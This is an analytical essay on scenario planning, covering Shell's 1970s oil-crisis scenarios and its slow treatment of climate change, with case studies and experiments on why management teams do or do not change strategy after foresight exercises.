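Wack writes that the B family of scenarios "destroyed the ground many of [the managers] had chosen to stand on". Top management then decided to use scenario planning in Shell's central offices and larger companies, and to informally warn the governments of oil-consuming countries.

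The scenarios' logic may not fully explain why they persuaded Shell's executives. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, draws on Wack's papers to describe a retreat at a monastery in Lurs, France, where Wack and his colleague Ted Newland set out to frustrate senior executives for four or five days, until the tension reached breaking point and they became open to the scenarios. Turnbull compares this to a method used by cults. If the scenarios worked partly because of the retreat, other organisations would find Shell's approach harder to copy than one that relied on argument alone.

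### No more than a third

Next the planners presented the scenarios to Shell's second tier of managers. The meetings were unusually long, the audience was appreciative, and the planners thought they had persuaded much of it. Over the following months they learned that no more than a third of Shell's "critical decision centers" were acting on the scenarios, while managers at the rest had found them interesting but carried on as before.

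Wack doesn't say how he arrived at this figure, so it is best read as an informed impression. But people seldom understate their own success, which makes the figure more believable than the successes reported in the same article. It also measures action, which is a tougher standard than belief. Although it shocked Wack's team, a third is a respectable result by that standard for a few months' work on a crisis that hadn't happened.

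Wack thought the scenarios had failed to change managers' minds because the planners had been trying to write a document that wouldn't embarrass them when they later compared it with events. Managers only consider options that make sense within their mental models. A manager who assumes demand will rise for ever can read about a disruption, agree that it's plausible and go back to choosing a site for the next refinery. Wack wrote that scenarios would be "like water on a stone" unless the planners changed those mental models.

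The 1973 scenarios were an attempt to change managers' minds. The most important change was to make disruption the expected case. The planners no longer knew of any believable way to avoid it, so they dropped the B family of scenarios, in which it was avoided. When there were six scenarios, an optimistic manager could pick a pleasant one and feel that he had taken part in the exercise. Now the only questions were when the disruption would come and how severe it would be.

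Many executives still wanted to keep building while the economy boomed. The planners added two "phantom" scenarios for them, which delayed the disruption by five and fifteen years, roughly the times it took to bring a new oil facility into service and to pay it off. The planners considered both scenarios illusions, but used them to estimate how much Shell would regret preparing for a shock that came late. Under the five-year phantom, a refinery begun in 1973 would have opened just as the disruption started, so a manager who had cancelled it would have had little to regret. Only the fifteen-year phantom gave much support to building. The discussion moved from whether the planners were right to what it would cost if they were wrong, which managers could calculate without agreeing with them.

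They also told each part of the company what the disruption would mean for its own work. The people who found and pumped oil were about to lose most of their concessions. Refiners and marketers would soon be in a low-growth industry, where a few years of rising demand would no longer rescue a refinery built too soon. National subsidiaries would each face a different shock and have to respond on their own. Wack had concluded that managers ignore even a correct picture of the world if it has no connection with their immediate concerns.

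### The embargo changed minds too

Wack's claim that the 1973 scenarios worked is very hard to test. He says in the same paper that if any managers had doubts, "the events of October soon made them believers". Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October, Arab oil ministers meeting in Kuwait agreed on production cuts and an embargo less than two weeks later, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled. By that winter, these events alone could have convinced managers at any oil company that a disruption was real.

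Still, managers who had spent months discussing producers' interests may have been quicker to see that the change was permanent, when others took it for a passing political quarrel. Wack says that Shell companies from Finland to New Zealand now shared a vocabulary for what was happening. If so, the scenarios mostly helped Shell learn faster from the shock. That is useful, but a danger that arrives only once and can't be undone would leave no time to learn.

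The surviving documents are also more tentative than Wack's recollections. Michael Jefferson joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974 and later went back through the scenario books. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) gives the highest price in the January 1973 book as $6.15 a barrel, in a scenario called "Energy Crisis". A May 1973 paper did concentrate on one alarming scenario, but described it as "an extreme assumption". Wack, recalling that year, wrote that the planners "knew it would happen". Jefferson also dates the term "the Rapids" to an October 1974 book, a year after the embargo, whereas Wack applies it to the 1973 scenarios. The planners had clearly singled out a supply crisis before the war, but they may not have been as sure about it, or as eloquent, as the 1985 article suggests.

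Jefferson has his own record to defend. He recalls telling Shell's chairman, David Barran, that oil would reach $10 to $12, a better guess than the planners'. He also recalls realising on a transatlantic flight in March 1976 that the Shah of Iran would eventually fall. Only one other member of the scenario team supported him. He calls Wack and Newland "incorrigible optimists" who took too little notice of the risk, and the Shah's fall surprised many people. This doesn't prove that Jefferson was the better forecaster, because people rarely include their failed predictions in memoirs, but it does suggest that people whose job is to challenge other managers' mental models can be just as attached to their own.

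### Who else saw it coming

Most Western experts did not expect a crisis. The historian Nuno Luis Madureira found in *The Energy Crises of the 1970s* (Bösch and Graf, eds., 2014) that officials and companies typically expected oil to cost between $3 and $4.50 a barrel in 1985, at 1971 prices. Leading economists regarded the producers' organisation, OPEC, as a failed cartel whose members would soon compete again. Some civil servants already called this the "rosy view".

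But Wack and Newland weren't alone in rejecting it. James Akins, who directed fuels and energy at the US State Department, reached a similar conclusion without any scenarios. He spoke fluent Arabic, knew people in Middle Eastern governments and had studied their recent decisions. In April 1973 he published an article in *Foreign Affairs* with the subtitle "This Time the Wolf Is Here". Turnbull records that BP warned the British government of a crisis at about the same time as Shell did. So several people with good information and an open mind did not need scenario planning to see the danger.

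Scenarios may have mattered more for getting a hearing. Madureira credits Wack with changing how Shell's management thought, while Akins found little support in the State Department and even less in the White House. This contrast is weak evidence that scenarios help persuade people, because Madureira's account of Shell relies mainly on Wack's article and on papers by other former Shell planners.

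Both men were also wrong about important things. They thought a crisis would come whether or not there was a war, and they expected a price of about $5 by 1975. They doubted that the producers could quickly spend a large increase in income, a doubt central to Wack's argument that those countries would hold back oil. The producers spent the money much faster than expected. The planners were right about the direction of change but partly wrong about the reasons for it, which is a reason to be careful about treating 1973 as proof of the method.

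Turnbull found in the British archives that a small policy unit in Edward Heath's government gave ministers three oil price scenarios in May 1973, in which a barrel rose from $2.20 to $3.75, $6 or $9. Victor Rothschild, a former research director of Shell, led the unit, which was called the Central Policy Review Staff, and several of its members came from oil companies. He told ministers that they had to enter "the world of futurology", where prices might quadruple. The scenarios are an exception to Madureira's claim that nobody came close to guessing the fourfold rise in price.

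Shell's warnings to the British government did little good. Barran and Rothschild first warned Heath in the autumn of 1971, when they thought the crisis was ten to twenty-five years away. The Department of Trade and Industry continued to predict falling prices, and officials were still arguing about what energy conservation meant when the embargo began. On 6 December 1973, during the crisis, Shell's head of planning came to Whitehall to explain it. He remembered that the head of the Civil Service slept through most of the talk, and that he only got the message across over lunch. The government had heard much the same warning as Shell's managers, partly from the same people, but responded much less.

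### What Shell did differently, and when

Mental preparation does little for an oil company unless the company builds, buys or sells something different as a result. The best test of whether the scenarios did this would be a dated list of refinery and tanker orders at Shell and its rivals for 1972 and 1973. A rougher test is to look at the decisions that former staff and historians describe.

| Decision | When | Did it set Shell apart? |
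|---|---|---|
| Investing in coal, nuclear power and mining (Turnbull) | From 1967 | Only partly, as other energy companies were also investing in nuclear power |
| Exploration that found the Brent oil field (Turnbull) | 1971 | No, Shell made the discovery jointly with Esso |
| Warning governments of a crisis (Turnbull) | From 1971 | No, BP did so too |
| Holding back an expansion in chemicals (Jefferson) | About 1975 | Unclear |
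| Refusing to expand refining in Europe (Jefferson) | 1981 | Unclear |
| Selling surplus oil while others stockpiled (Wack) | 1981 | Yes |

The early items on this list only weakly support the legend. Shell's diversification started with Newland's long-range study in 1967, before Wack came to London. Scenarios weren't needed to recommend nuclear power either. Fosbrook (2017) notes in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* that energy companies invested heavily in it during the 1960s on the basis of ordinary forecasts.

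A scenario exercise can change a company's decision and leave the company worse off. Before the embargo, the Shell decision with the clearest link to scenarios was the purchase in 1973 of half of Gulf General Atomics, which was developing a gas-cooled nuclear reactor. Jefferson traces the purchase to scenario work from 1971, and Shell's head of planning later said the work of Newland and his colleagues had led directly to the company's investments in coal and nuclear power. Shell eventually concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and Gulf bought back Shell's share in 1981.

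The most natural response to the A family of scenarios would have been to stop building refineries. Wack explains that he added the phantom scenarios because, in early 1973, many executives were reluctant to slow the expansion of refineries and tankers. He does not report that they then slowed it before October.

There is more evidence that scenarios influenced decisions after the embargo. In 1975 Shell's chemicals planners saw sales recovering and considered a major expansion. Jefferson, helped by the scenario work, persuaded them that customers were only restocking. In 1981 he used a scenario called "Hard Times" to stop an expansion of refining in Europe. He says the scenario team had a major influence on investment, mainly by cooling "ill-founded optimism". Shell claims gains in the billions from refineries that it sold or chose not to replace. These savings are hard to check without knowing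 what Shell would otherwise have built, and by then its rivals had also noticed that demand was weak. Shell's sale of surplus oil in 1981 is a better example. According to the *Harvard Business Review*'s introduction to Wack's article, other companies were stockpiling after the Iran–Iraq war broke out, and Shell sold before prices collapsed.

In an admiring profile of Wack for strategy+business, Art Kleiner acknowledges that Shell often didn't act on its scenarios and made some expensive mistakes in the 1970s and 1980s. He adds that most companies also struggle to turn the stories they imagine into decisions.

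Even after these caveats, historians disagree about how much influence the scenarios had. Fosbrook argues that scenarios gained their standing in business through the charisma of "thought leaders" such as Wack. Turnbull accepts that Wack and his admirers built much of his reputation afterwards, but argues that Wack's papers show a real influence on the company. Both can be right. The scenarios brought a danger to the attention of Shell's leaders a year before it arrived, and apparently changed some senior managers' beliefs. But nearly all their good effects on what Shell built and sold came after October 1973, when events were pushing the company in the same direction.

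### Climate change

Climate change is a better test than the oil shock of whether scenarios can bring up a subject that a company would prefer to avoid. The oil shock was going to come from outside Shell, whereas Shell's own products help to cause climate change, and taking it seriously could mean selling less of them.

In *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), the historian Jenny Andersson reports that the Shell scenario papers held at Oxford's business school hardly mention the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels, although the scenario team wrote about cultural values, the decline of the British Empire and the psychology of protest. She concludes that Shell did not use scenarios to discuss carbon dioxide until the late 1980s. In 1988 the planning department produced a confidential report on the greenhouse effect, which proposed using scenarios to study it. The report isn't in the scenario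 archive, and Andersson infers that the subject was restricted within the department.

Andersson notes that the archive neither shows that Shell tried to discredit early warnings about the climate, as some other oil companies did, nor rules it out. The archive may also be incomplete. Jefferson, who worked on planning for Shell's British company in the 1980s, describes an 87-page internal study of the greenhouse effect finished in November 1985, and a British scenario report from October 1986 with a whole section on weather and climate change. By October 1989, one of the main company's two global scenarios was "Sustainable World", in which environmental pressure restructured industry. So the silence on climate change ended a little earlier than Andersson's evidence suggests, first in Shell's British company, where at least one planner had been interested in the climate since his schooldays.

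Even so, the subject was missing from the centre's scenarios for most of two decades. Ignorance doesn't fully explain this. Turnbull mentions that the chemist James Lovelock wrote a high-pollution scenario for Shell in 1966, and Jefferson says Shell helped to pay for a 1977 scientific workshop that led to a book on the carbon cycle. Climate science was less settled then, and an oil company in the 1970s had more urgent worries, but scenario planning was supposed to help managers look beyond those.

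Shell's response looks a good deal like implicatory denial. Andersson quotes the 1988 report, which did not deny that the industry had some responsibility, but judged that "it will not be appropriate to take the whole burden", because only governments could tackle the problem. The argument has some merit, since one company that stopped selling oil would mostly have lost its customers to other suppliers. But it was also very convenient for an oil company, and it left open what Shell should do about its own share of the burden.

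From then on, according to Jefferson, Shell's scenario team published one set of scenarios after another that dealt with the climate. A 1995 scenario had renewable sources supplying half of the world's primary energy by 2050, and one from 2013 had warming exceed 2°C. Yet these scenarios described what governments, technologies and consumers might do. Jefferson writes that whether Shell itself could hold down the world's demand for energy was "not uppermost". Turnbull ranks Shell as the fifth-largest corporate emitter of carbon dioxide and accuses it of paying lip service to decarbonisation. It seems that a company can publish accurate scenarios about a danger for thirty years without letting them determine what it sells.

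### Scenarios for other people's minds

Andersson explains the gap by arguing that the scenarios were meant to influence governments and the public as well as change managers' minds. In the late 1960s and 1970s, the producing countries were claiming ownership of their oil, environmentalists were arguing that growth had limits, and Western governments were considering regulation or nationalisation. Shell's planners responded with pairs of scenarios that contrasted a future in which open markets and multinational companies brought prosperity with one in which state control brought conflict and decline. Accepting these as the alternatives meant accepting much of Shell's politics.

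In a 1979 planning document that Andersson cites, the planners discussed how to overcome local resistance to large industrial projects by involving people early, so that they would feel they were "creating their own future". The planners recognised that the company's actions might look manipulative. Andersson concludes that they were mainly concerned with calming environmental protest, and much less with the damage people were protesting about.

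Turnbull's work on the Heath government supports her. Shell's planners wanted consuming countries to save energy because countries that needed less oil would be harder for OPEC to threaten and less inclined to nationalise oil companies. The planners also argued that governments which held energy prices down discouraged both new supplies and efficiency. Their warning about the crisis was sincere and turned out to be right, and the remedy they proposed suited Shell.

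Scenarios can both unsettle a company's directors and inform outsiders, but these purposes conflict. To unsettle directors, planners need the freedom to describe futures in which the company is at fault or has no place, yet they have a reason to leave those futures out if they expect ministers and journalists to read their work. The 1972 scenarios went to Shell's directors before they went to governments, which may be one reason the scenarios were so uncomfortable.

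Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, who both worked on scenarios at Shell, defended the practice in the *Harvard Business Review* (2013). They say that it "has never really been about predicting the future", so critics who count hits and misses have misunderstood it. They value it for starting conversations that a company wouldn't otherwise have. They also acknowledge that scenarios shaped Shell's strategy only at times, and that the company nearly shut the team down at least three times. For their book, *The Essence of Scenarios*, they interviewed almost every living veteran of the scenario team, as well as Shell's top executives.

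That is a valuable record, and few companies have kept a foresight team for so long. But people who spent their careers on scenarios are likely to remember them as useful, and executives may like to remember themselves as open-minded. The defence also makes failure hard to recognise, because supporters can credit a correct scenario with preparing the company and excuse a wrong one by saying it was never a prediction. A fair test would have to compare what managers believed and did before and after the scenarios, which experimenters have since tried to measure with other groups.

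### How Shell describes the link now

Shell now claims a looser connection between scenarios and decisions than the 1973 legend implies. In a film on Shell's website, the scholar Philip Bobbitt says scenario planning isn't really about the future but about "how you make decisions now". Peter Voser, Shell's chief executive from 2009 to 2014, is quoted in *The Essence of the Shell Art*, a part of the veterans' book, as saying that scenarios help with fundamental long-term choices, which he distinguished from next year's annual plan.

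The most precise version is in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005), published while its co-author Peter Cornelius was Shell's chief economist. The paper connects scenarios with strategy through "real options", which are rights, but not obligations, to make an investment later. For example, the pump firm from the first section might pay a second chip factory £50,000 a year to stay ready to supply it. Scenarios can help the firm notice that such an option exists, judge what it's worth and decide when to use it. Directors who think a flood unlikely can still agree to pay £50,000. The weakness is that a company can keep buying small options for years and never use one.

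In ICAEW's more recent *How scenarios help navigate an uncertain world*, Jeremy Bentham, who headed Shell's scenario team, says scenario thinking runs through the strategy Shell adopted in 2021. Such diffuse influence may well be real, but outsiders can't check it unless they know which decisions would have been different without the scenarios.

Scenarios influenced Shell more over time, for reasons that had little to do with foresight. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, write that senior leaders took more ownership of the scenarios that followed the famous early ones. These later scenarios had a far deeper impact, though they were perhaps less brilliant. Shell also had to train people and redesign its whole planning system before the method became established.

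## Why do some management teams leave a scenario exercise with their beliefs unchanged?

No more than a third of Shell's decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios, and Wack concluded that his planners had failed to reach the other managers' mental models. Researchers who later ran scenario exercises at other companies found that some managers had already seen the danger but could not think of a way out, so a vivid account of the future only gave them another reason to avoid the subject.

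### Four questions about a risky decision

Janis and Mann's idea of defensive avoidance belongs to a wider theory of how people behave when every option in a decision could hurt them. Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues (2008) apply the theory to company strategy in *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*. In their version, a management team's behaviour depends on how it answers four questions.

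The team first considers whether carrying on as before is seriously risky. If the pump firm's directors think the chip factory will never flood, they renew the contract calmly and don't look for more information. Janis and Mann call this unconflicted adherence.

If carrying on might be dangerous, the directors next ask whether changing is dangerous too. Suppose another factory, on a hill, sells identical chips at the same price. The directors can switch with little stress or thought, which is unconflicted change. But if the hilltop factory charges a third more and its chips have been failing in other firms' pumps, both options look bad.

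The managers' response then depends on whether they think they can find a better option. If they don't, they turn to defensive avoidance. They put the subject off until next year's budget, decide that it's a matter for the bank, or remind one another that the old factory has never missed a delivery. Their stress starts high and then drops because they have stopped thinking about its cause.

If the directors do hope to find a better solution, their response depends on whether they have time to look for it. If the river is already rising, they may panic, which Janis and Mann call hypervigilance. If they have six months, they can be vigilant, which is the only one of the five patterns that involves a careful search. Vigilant directors are moderately worried and use what they find.

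More fear doesn't always produce more thought, because directors don't look for alternatives when they are calm or when they have no hope of finding one. A scenario exercise mainly makes the danger of carrying on more vivid, which may start calm directors searching. But if directors are already frightened and see no alternative, the exercise adds to their stress without giving them hope, and the theory predicts that they will avoid the subject even more.

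Wright and colleagues therefore think the best time for an exercise is after managers have recognised a serious threat but before they start defending themselves against it. They acknowledge that little is known about how long that interval lasts, or whether it exists at all. The theory also holds that people slip into avoidance automatically, without noticing, so an interviewer can't ask them about it and has to infer it from what they say. Anyone looking for avoidance can find it in many innocent remarks.

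### A threat without an alternative

Hodgkinson and Wright (2002) described their own largely unsuccessful exercise in *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team*. Reporting a failure was unusual in a field full of success stories, which *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint".

Their client was a large company they call Beta Co. Before the exercise, they interviewed its nine senior managers, who could see that new technology might replace the company's main product. One said that if they went on as they were, "in 10 years from now we won't be here". But the managers were also afraid of change. The company's latest experimental venture had been slow and humbling, and one manager described the team as "talented amateurs" in the areas it might move into.

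Wright and colleagues quote remarks from these interviews that they regard as examples of all three forms of defensive avoidance. Several managers delayed, saying there was no real rush because the product had another ten or twenty years. Some passed the decision to the board. One manager had joined the company to help it diversify, and had warned that technology could kill the main product, perhaps as early as 2005. But the same manager also suggested that Beta Co might not need to diversify if it came to dominate that product's market.

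During the exercise, the managers concluded that several technological changes were certain to make their main product obsolete eventually. Wright and colleagues write that the exercise served only to "rub salt into a wound", since none of the other strategies the managers devised held up across the scenarios and the company was left with its existing one.

Beta Co's managers already believed in the danger and had said so before the first workshop, and the scenarios gave them no reason to doubt it. The exercise did not change their belief that they had no better alternative. This is close to implicatory denial, but more sympathetic than the usual version, because these managers looked for a way to act on what they knew and didn't find one.

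### A bottler that found one

For comparison, Wright and colleagues describe an exercise at CBC Co, a Glasgow company that blended, stored and bottled whisky for its parent group and outside brands. They interviewed six senior managers, asking the same questions Hodgkinson and Wright had used. At that stage the managers' main ambition was to bottle 25% more.

Three workshops followed. In the first, the managers discussed what they had said in the interviews. One noticed that they had mentioned fewer vulnerabilities than expected, and another wondered whether that was healthy or complacent. In the second, an outsider whose job was to challenge them spoke about how companies create value and who benefits from it. One manager responded, "I am depressed, we are being stuffed by our customers".

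The managers worked out why. CBC paid for and stored large stocks of bottles, labels and caps, and rearranged its production whenever a customer placed a late order. They had always considered this flexibility the company's main advantage, but now saw that CBC was carrying risks for both its suppliers and its customers and getting little in return. In the scenarios they built in the third workshop, distributors grew so powerful that CBC could lose access to its markets.

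The managers also decided that CBC could respond by taking over the supply chain for the whole group, with computer systems that let customers track their orders. They presented the idea to the group's board, and about eighteen months after the exercise the director of whisky operations told the researchers that CBC had become the group's supply chain unit.

The exercise appears to have revealed a danger, changed managers' beliefs and led to a different decision. The evidence for the decision is one participant's account, though they could not easily have imagined or exaggerated a new role in the group. The researchers do not report whether the decision made CBC safer or more profitable.

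### Were the two teams really different?

To explain the results, the researchers went back to the interviews held before each exercise and sorted the managers' remarks into categories from Janis and Mann's theory. At CBC they classified 84 of 576 remarks. The table gives each category's share of the classified remarks.

| What the remark expressed | Beta Co | CBC Co |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying on is seriously risky | 12% | 23% |
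| Changing is seriously risky | 10% | 0% |
| Carrying on is not seriously risky | 0% | 40% |
| It is realistic to hope for a better strategy | 0% | 10% |
| It is unrealistic to hope for a better strategy | 16% | 1% |
| Delay | 16% | 2% |
| Buck-passing | 6% | 7% |
| Bolstering the present strategy | 11% | 4% |
| Little use of information or planning for contingencies | 29% | 13% |

Wright and colleagues conclude that CBC's managers had no need to defend themselves against a dilemma because they had not yet recognised one. They are right about the dilemma, but the managers had certainly recognised a danger. About twice as large a share of their remarks concerned serious risk as at Beta Co, and one manager said that the company could not survive losing either of its two main brands. The larger difference from Beta Co is that none of CBC's managers seemed afraid of changing and hardly any had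 given up hope of something better.

This fits the theory reasonably well, though the study describes CBC's response as unconflicted change in one place and as vigilant in another. Janis and Mann treat these as different patterns, since people in the first are under little stress and people in the second search carefully because they are worried.

The classification is the weakest part of the comparison, because the researchers put much the same kind of remark into different categories. They recorded a belief that carrying on wasn't seriously risky when a CBC manager said the company was in a good position in a turbulent industry. They recorded bolstering when a Beta Co manager called the company's performance and record its key strength, and procrastination when another Beta Co manager expected a healthy market for five or ten more years.

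The gap between the two companies depends heavily on how the researchers categorised remarks. Delay, buck-passing and bolstering together make up 33% of the remarks at Beta Co and 13% at CBC. But another 40% of CBC's remarks, or about 34 of them, expressed confidence in the present course. If the researchers had counted half of those as bolstering, both companies would have been at 33%.

The researchers were also more lenient with CBC about buck-passing. They point out that CBC belonged to a larger group and may really have been unable to make some decisions without its parent. That's fair, and the managers did need the group board's approval in the end. But Beta Co's managers also answered to a board, and when they said the decision belonged to it, the researchers took this as an attempt to shift responsibility.

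None of this need be deliberate. The researchers knew how each exercise had ended when they interpreted the interviews, and it's natural to hear avoidance in people who later avoided something. Two research assistants checked the CBC transcripts for passages the researchers had missed, but they did not classify the remarks independently, which would have been a better check. The researchers did print all 84 remarks so that readers could disagree with their interpretations, though at least two seem to repeat others.

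Another problem is that the study counts an exercise as successful if the company changes its strategy. Beta Co's managers may have been right to keep theirs. A company with a declining product, ten good years left and no talent for anything else can reasonably keep selling the product and return the money to its owners. An outsider would need to know what happened to Beta Co, and to the companies that diversified, before calling the managers' response a defence against stress.

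The facilitators may also have been part of the problem. In 2006 the Oxford strategy scholar Richard Whittington criticised the Beta Co study, and its authors replied. In *Completing the Practice Turn in Strategy Research*, Whittington argued more broadly that researchers study either what people do inside an organisation or the wider effects outside it, without connecting the two. He proposed a framework that covers strategy work, its methods and the people who do it. A study of Beta Co using this framework would examine the scenario method and the consultants as closely as the managers' psychology. Another week of looking for alternatives might have produced one, but a researcher who also ran the workshop is badly placed to judge that.

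### The same dilemma at two rivals

Research on companies that held no scenario workshop gives some support to the idea that hope matters. Perini, Carneiro and Miller (2024), in *Strategic inertia and renewal*, compared two large Brazilian firms that sold consumer goods through sales representatives. They interviewed five current or former senior managers from each. Both firms were proud of their past, and their results worsened as shops and websites took customers from direct selling.

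One executive at the firm that failed to adapt remembered thinking that not changing was "sure death", and that changing in the wrong way was too. This is the dilemma Janis and Mann describe. Managers at the rival firm were also afraid, mainly that opening shops would upset the representatives. But the rival tested its online platform in a few areas first, and it had one team work on short-term efficiency while another looked for what might set the firm apart in future. Small trials make change less frightening and can show managers that a better option exists.

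But the two firms differed in many other ways. At the firm that stuck to its old strategy, a headquarters abroad made the important decisions, some departments earned full bonuses while the firm missed its sales and profit targets, and managers who questioned the plan feared for their jobs. At the rival, the founders still sat on the board, and managers were used to arguing until they agreed. Even there, people stopped speaking openly for a while when the founders disagreed about the new strategy.

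Perini and colleagues conclude that such causes work in combination, and that the same pride or the same bad results can lead to opposite responses. They asked people to explain events going back to 2009, but did so in 2020 and 2021, when everyone knew which firm had adapted. Their findings make it harder to believe that one psychological mechanism explains why CBC adapted and Beta Co did not.

### Five doubtful directors and a confident chief executive

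A shortage of alternatives was not the main problem at Alpha-a, a maker of electronic controls for specialised engines. In *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions* (2010), O'Keefe and Wright describe the company's plan to expand production from about 20,000 to 100,000 units a year. The expansion would cost more than $34 million, the largest investment in the parent company's thirty-year history. When the parent couldn't raise the money in the usual ways, its board decided to sell its most profitable division.

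The plan relied on one big customer's forecasts. That customer had supplied most of the data in the investment prospectus, which predicted that Alpha-a would control 87% of the world market for its product. The customer had first expected to need 5,000 units a month in 2006, but after repeated revisions its forecast was down to about 2,700 by August 2005. That month, the company started a scenario exercise to decide how large the expansion should be.

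O'Keefe and Wright interviewed six directors privately, and all but the chief executive expressed serious doubts about the company's course. In October the facilitators circulated a 22-page report of what the directors had said, without names.

From what Klein and others say about silence, this should have helped, because each doubtful director could now see that a large majority shared their doubts. Instead, four of the six directors, including the chief executive, withdrew from the exercise. The strategy director and the chief technology officer continued and helped build four scenarios, which showed that the expansion plan was fragile and that the company had better options.

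It did not change the decision. By January 2006 two of the doubtful directors had left the company and two more had effectively been demoted. The expansion stopped only after the customer refused to commit to a contract. By then Alpha-a had lost about $7 million in deposits on new equipment, and the chief executive later resigned.

The exercise failed here even though people believed in the danger and the scenarios pointed to better alternatives. The directors who doubted the plan did not have the power, or perhaps the nerve, to stop it. O'Keefe and Wright also find delay, buck-passing and bolstering in these interviews, but they don't think unconscious defences can explain such extreme inertia, because the pressure for change was obvious to everyone.

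Fear for their jobs is a simpler explanation. The parent was selling its most profitable division, and directors who didn't know what their roles would be afterwards had good reason to stay quiet. Anonymity probably gave them little protection in a group of six, particularly as the report had sections on leadership and morale. O'Keefe and Wright think the directors could have identified one another only if they already knew who disagreed with the plan, which people in a small boardroom often do.

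Chief executives also played a large part at both companies where exercises failed. At Beta Co, as O'Keefe and Wright recall, the chief executive had a strong need for control, and the exercise undermined her belief that she could shape the company's future. At Alpha-a, the chief executive remained confident even though everyone else had doubts. A facilitator can't solve either problem by building better scenarios.

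### Managers who prefer the distant future

Some leaders enjoy scenarios and still change little about what they do now. *Scenario Planning, Strategic Practice and Top Management Team Hyperopia* describes the leaders of Defenserve, a pseudonym for a British defence services site with about 1,200 employees. Hyperopia is the medical term for long-sightedness. These leaders used scenario planning extensively and had clear, optimistic ideas about the company's future, in some cases fifty years ahead.

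The researchers collected data there for eighteen months and found that the same leaders took little interest in the site's daily work. More than 80% of the site's strategic initiatives over the previous decade had failed, and its staffing costs were an estimated 25% over budget. Many of the workforce's ideas for improvement never reached the top. After the government cut defence spending in 2010, the leaders quickly looked for new long-term business but paid little attention to how the cuts would affect their existing work.

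Managers can comfortably discuss a danger they place thirty years away because it requires no spending this year. The study's historical example, British Aluminium, suggests how a long-term vision can itself become an untested belief. The company's directors, many of whom came from the armed forces or government, counted on continued state support. They accepted a "gentleman's agreement" on electricity for a new smelter, based on optimistic projections for a nuclear power station. The station opened late, power costs were crippling, and the smelter closed after ten years.

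Neither example shows that scenario planning makes managers neglect the present. The researchers chose the label "hyperopia" after seeing their data, and they acknowledge that long-sighted leaders may simply be the kind of people who like scenarios. Half of Defenserve's leaders had come from the armed forces and were used to giving orders, which alone might explain why they heard so little from their staff. The 80% failure rate is also hard to interpret without a figure for similar sites. British Aluminium's directors were fixed on a particular future, but the study doesn't say that they used formal scenarios.

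*Managerial hyperopia* (Burt, Mackay and Perchard, 2013), which also relies on a single case, makes the more modest suggestion that foresight work can harm a company's present performance if its leaders don't balance it with attention to operations. This seems plausible, and it would help explain how a team can complete one exercise after another without changing what it currently does.

### Can interviews show who will listen?

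Wright and colleagues think a facilitator can use interviews to tell in advance which teams would avoid the subject, so that companies could avoid a painful and useless exercise. They use seven questions from a book by van der Heijden, one of the study's co-authors. The questions cover the manager's background and role, the three issues they would most like information about, how those issues would develop in a good future and in a bad one, the landmark events in the company's history, the major decisions ahead, and the manager's epitaph.

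According to Wright and colleagues, practitioners can use the answers to judge "with reasonable confidence" whether a team is receptive. But two years later, when O'Keefe and Wright asked whether they could have predicted what happened at Alpha-a, they had "no clear answer". They thought the range of views in the interviews could have served as a warning. They also wondered whether they should have kept the notes to themselves and gone straight to building scenarios, so that the directors could reach a shared view more gradually.

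The interviews are hard to use as a test of the exercise because they were also part of it. CBC's managers discussed a summary of their interviews, which got them thinking. At Alpha-a, the same step drove most of the directors away. A facilitator who plans to show managers their own answers has to consider how the managers' boss will react to them.

The interviews should still be useful if the facilitator keeps them private. The facilitator can learn whether managers already see the danger, whether they think a better option is available, and whether they regard the decision as theirs. If they see a danger but no better option, it makes sense to spend the first sessions looking for alternatives before describing the danger in more detail. That advice follows from Janis and Mann's theory, though none of these studies tested it.

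A facilitator can't tell from the interviews whether the present strategy is wrong, because managers who had carefully examined and rejected every alternative might sound much like Beta Co's. The facilitator also can't learn from them what a powerful person will do when the exercise threatens a favourite project, or whether a reorganisation next month will frighten everyone into silence.

Researchers could test how well the method predicts by interviewing the management teams of forty companies, having people who would not be running the workshops classify the remarks, and recording a prediction for each company before its first session. A year later, someone who hadn't seen the predictions would check what each company had decided. If half the companies changed course, coin tosses would predict 27 or more of the forty outcomes correctly only about 2% of the time, so a score of 27 would be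 impressive. With only Beta Co and CBC to predict, coin tosses would get both right a quarter of the time.

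## What do controlled experiments show about foresight techniques?

When researchers study one company at a time, they can't easily tell whether an exercise changed the managers or they were about to change anyway. Experimenters can give an exercise to some people and not others, then compare what the two groups believe and do. But most participants are students or volunteers, who spend an hour or two on the problem and lose little if they get it wrong.

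### Giving up a strategy that used to work

Gerard Hodgkinson, who helped run the unsuccessful workshop at Beta Co, later tested scenarios in a laboratory. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) had people play a business simulation over several rounds. A strategy that had worked well for the players stopped working, and they could succeed only by switching to another. Players who imagined several different futures for their industry were more likely to switch.

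The scenarios worked indirectly, by making players more likely to believe in a new strategy, which then made them more likely to switch. This fits what happened at Beta Co, whose managers had no other strategy they believed in. The link from belief to switching is less certain than the link from scenarios to belief, because experimenters can decide who does a scenario exercise but not who comes to believe in a new strategy. Some players may have decided to switch for other reasons and then convinced themselves that the new strategy was right.

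Scenarios helped less when the old strategy had been very successful. A player who has done well with a strategy for eight rounds has better evidence for it than one who has done well for three, so wanting a stronger argument before dropping it can be reasonable rather than stubborn. But if conditions have changed, past success is weak evidence that the strategy will work in the next round.

A case from NASA supports the same conclusion. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises González and Heracleous's study of the Johnson Space Center, which had long dominated human spaceflight. In 2005 the centre's director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the centre became an "integrator" that linked NASA with commercial and foreign partners.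 Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which reinforced what they already assumed. The integrator idea still gained support later, and the centre formed alliances with industry and created the post of chief technologist. It's hard to say how much of this the scenarios caused, since commercial spaceflight was growing anyway.

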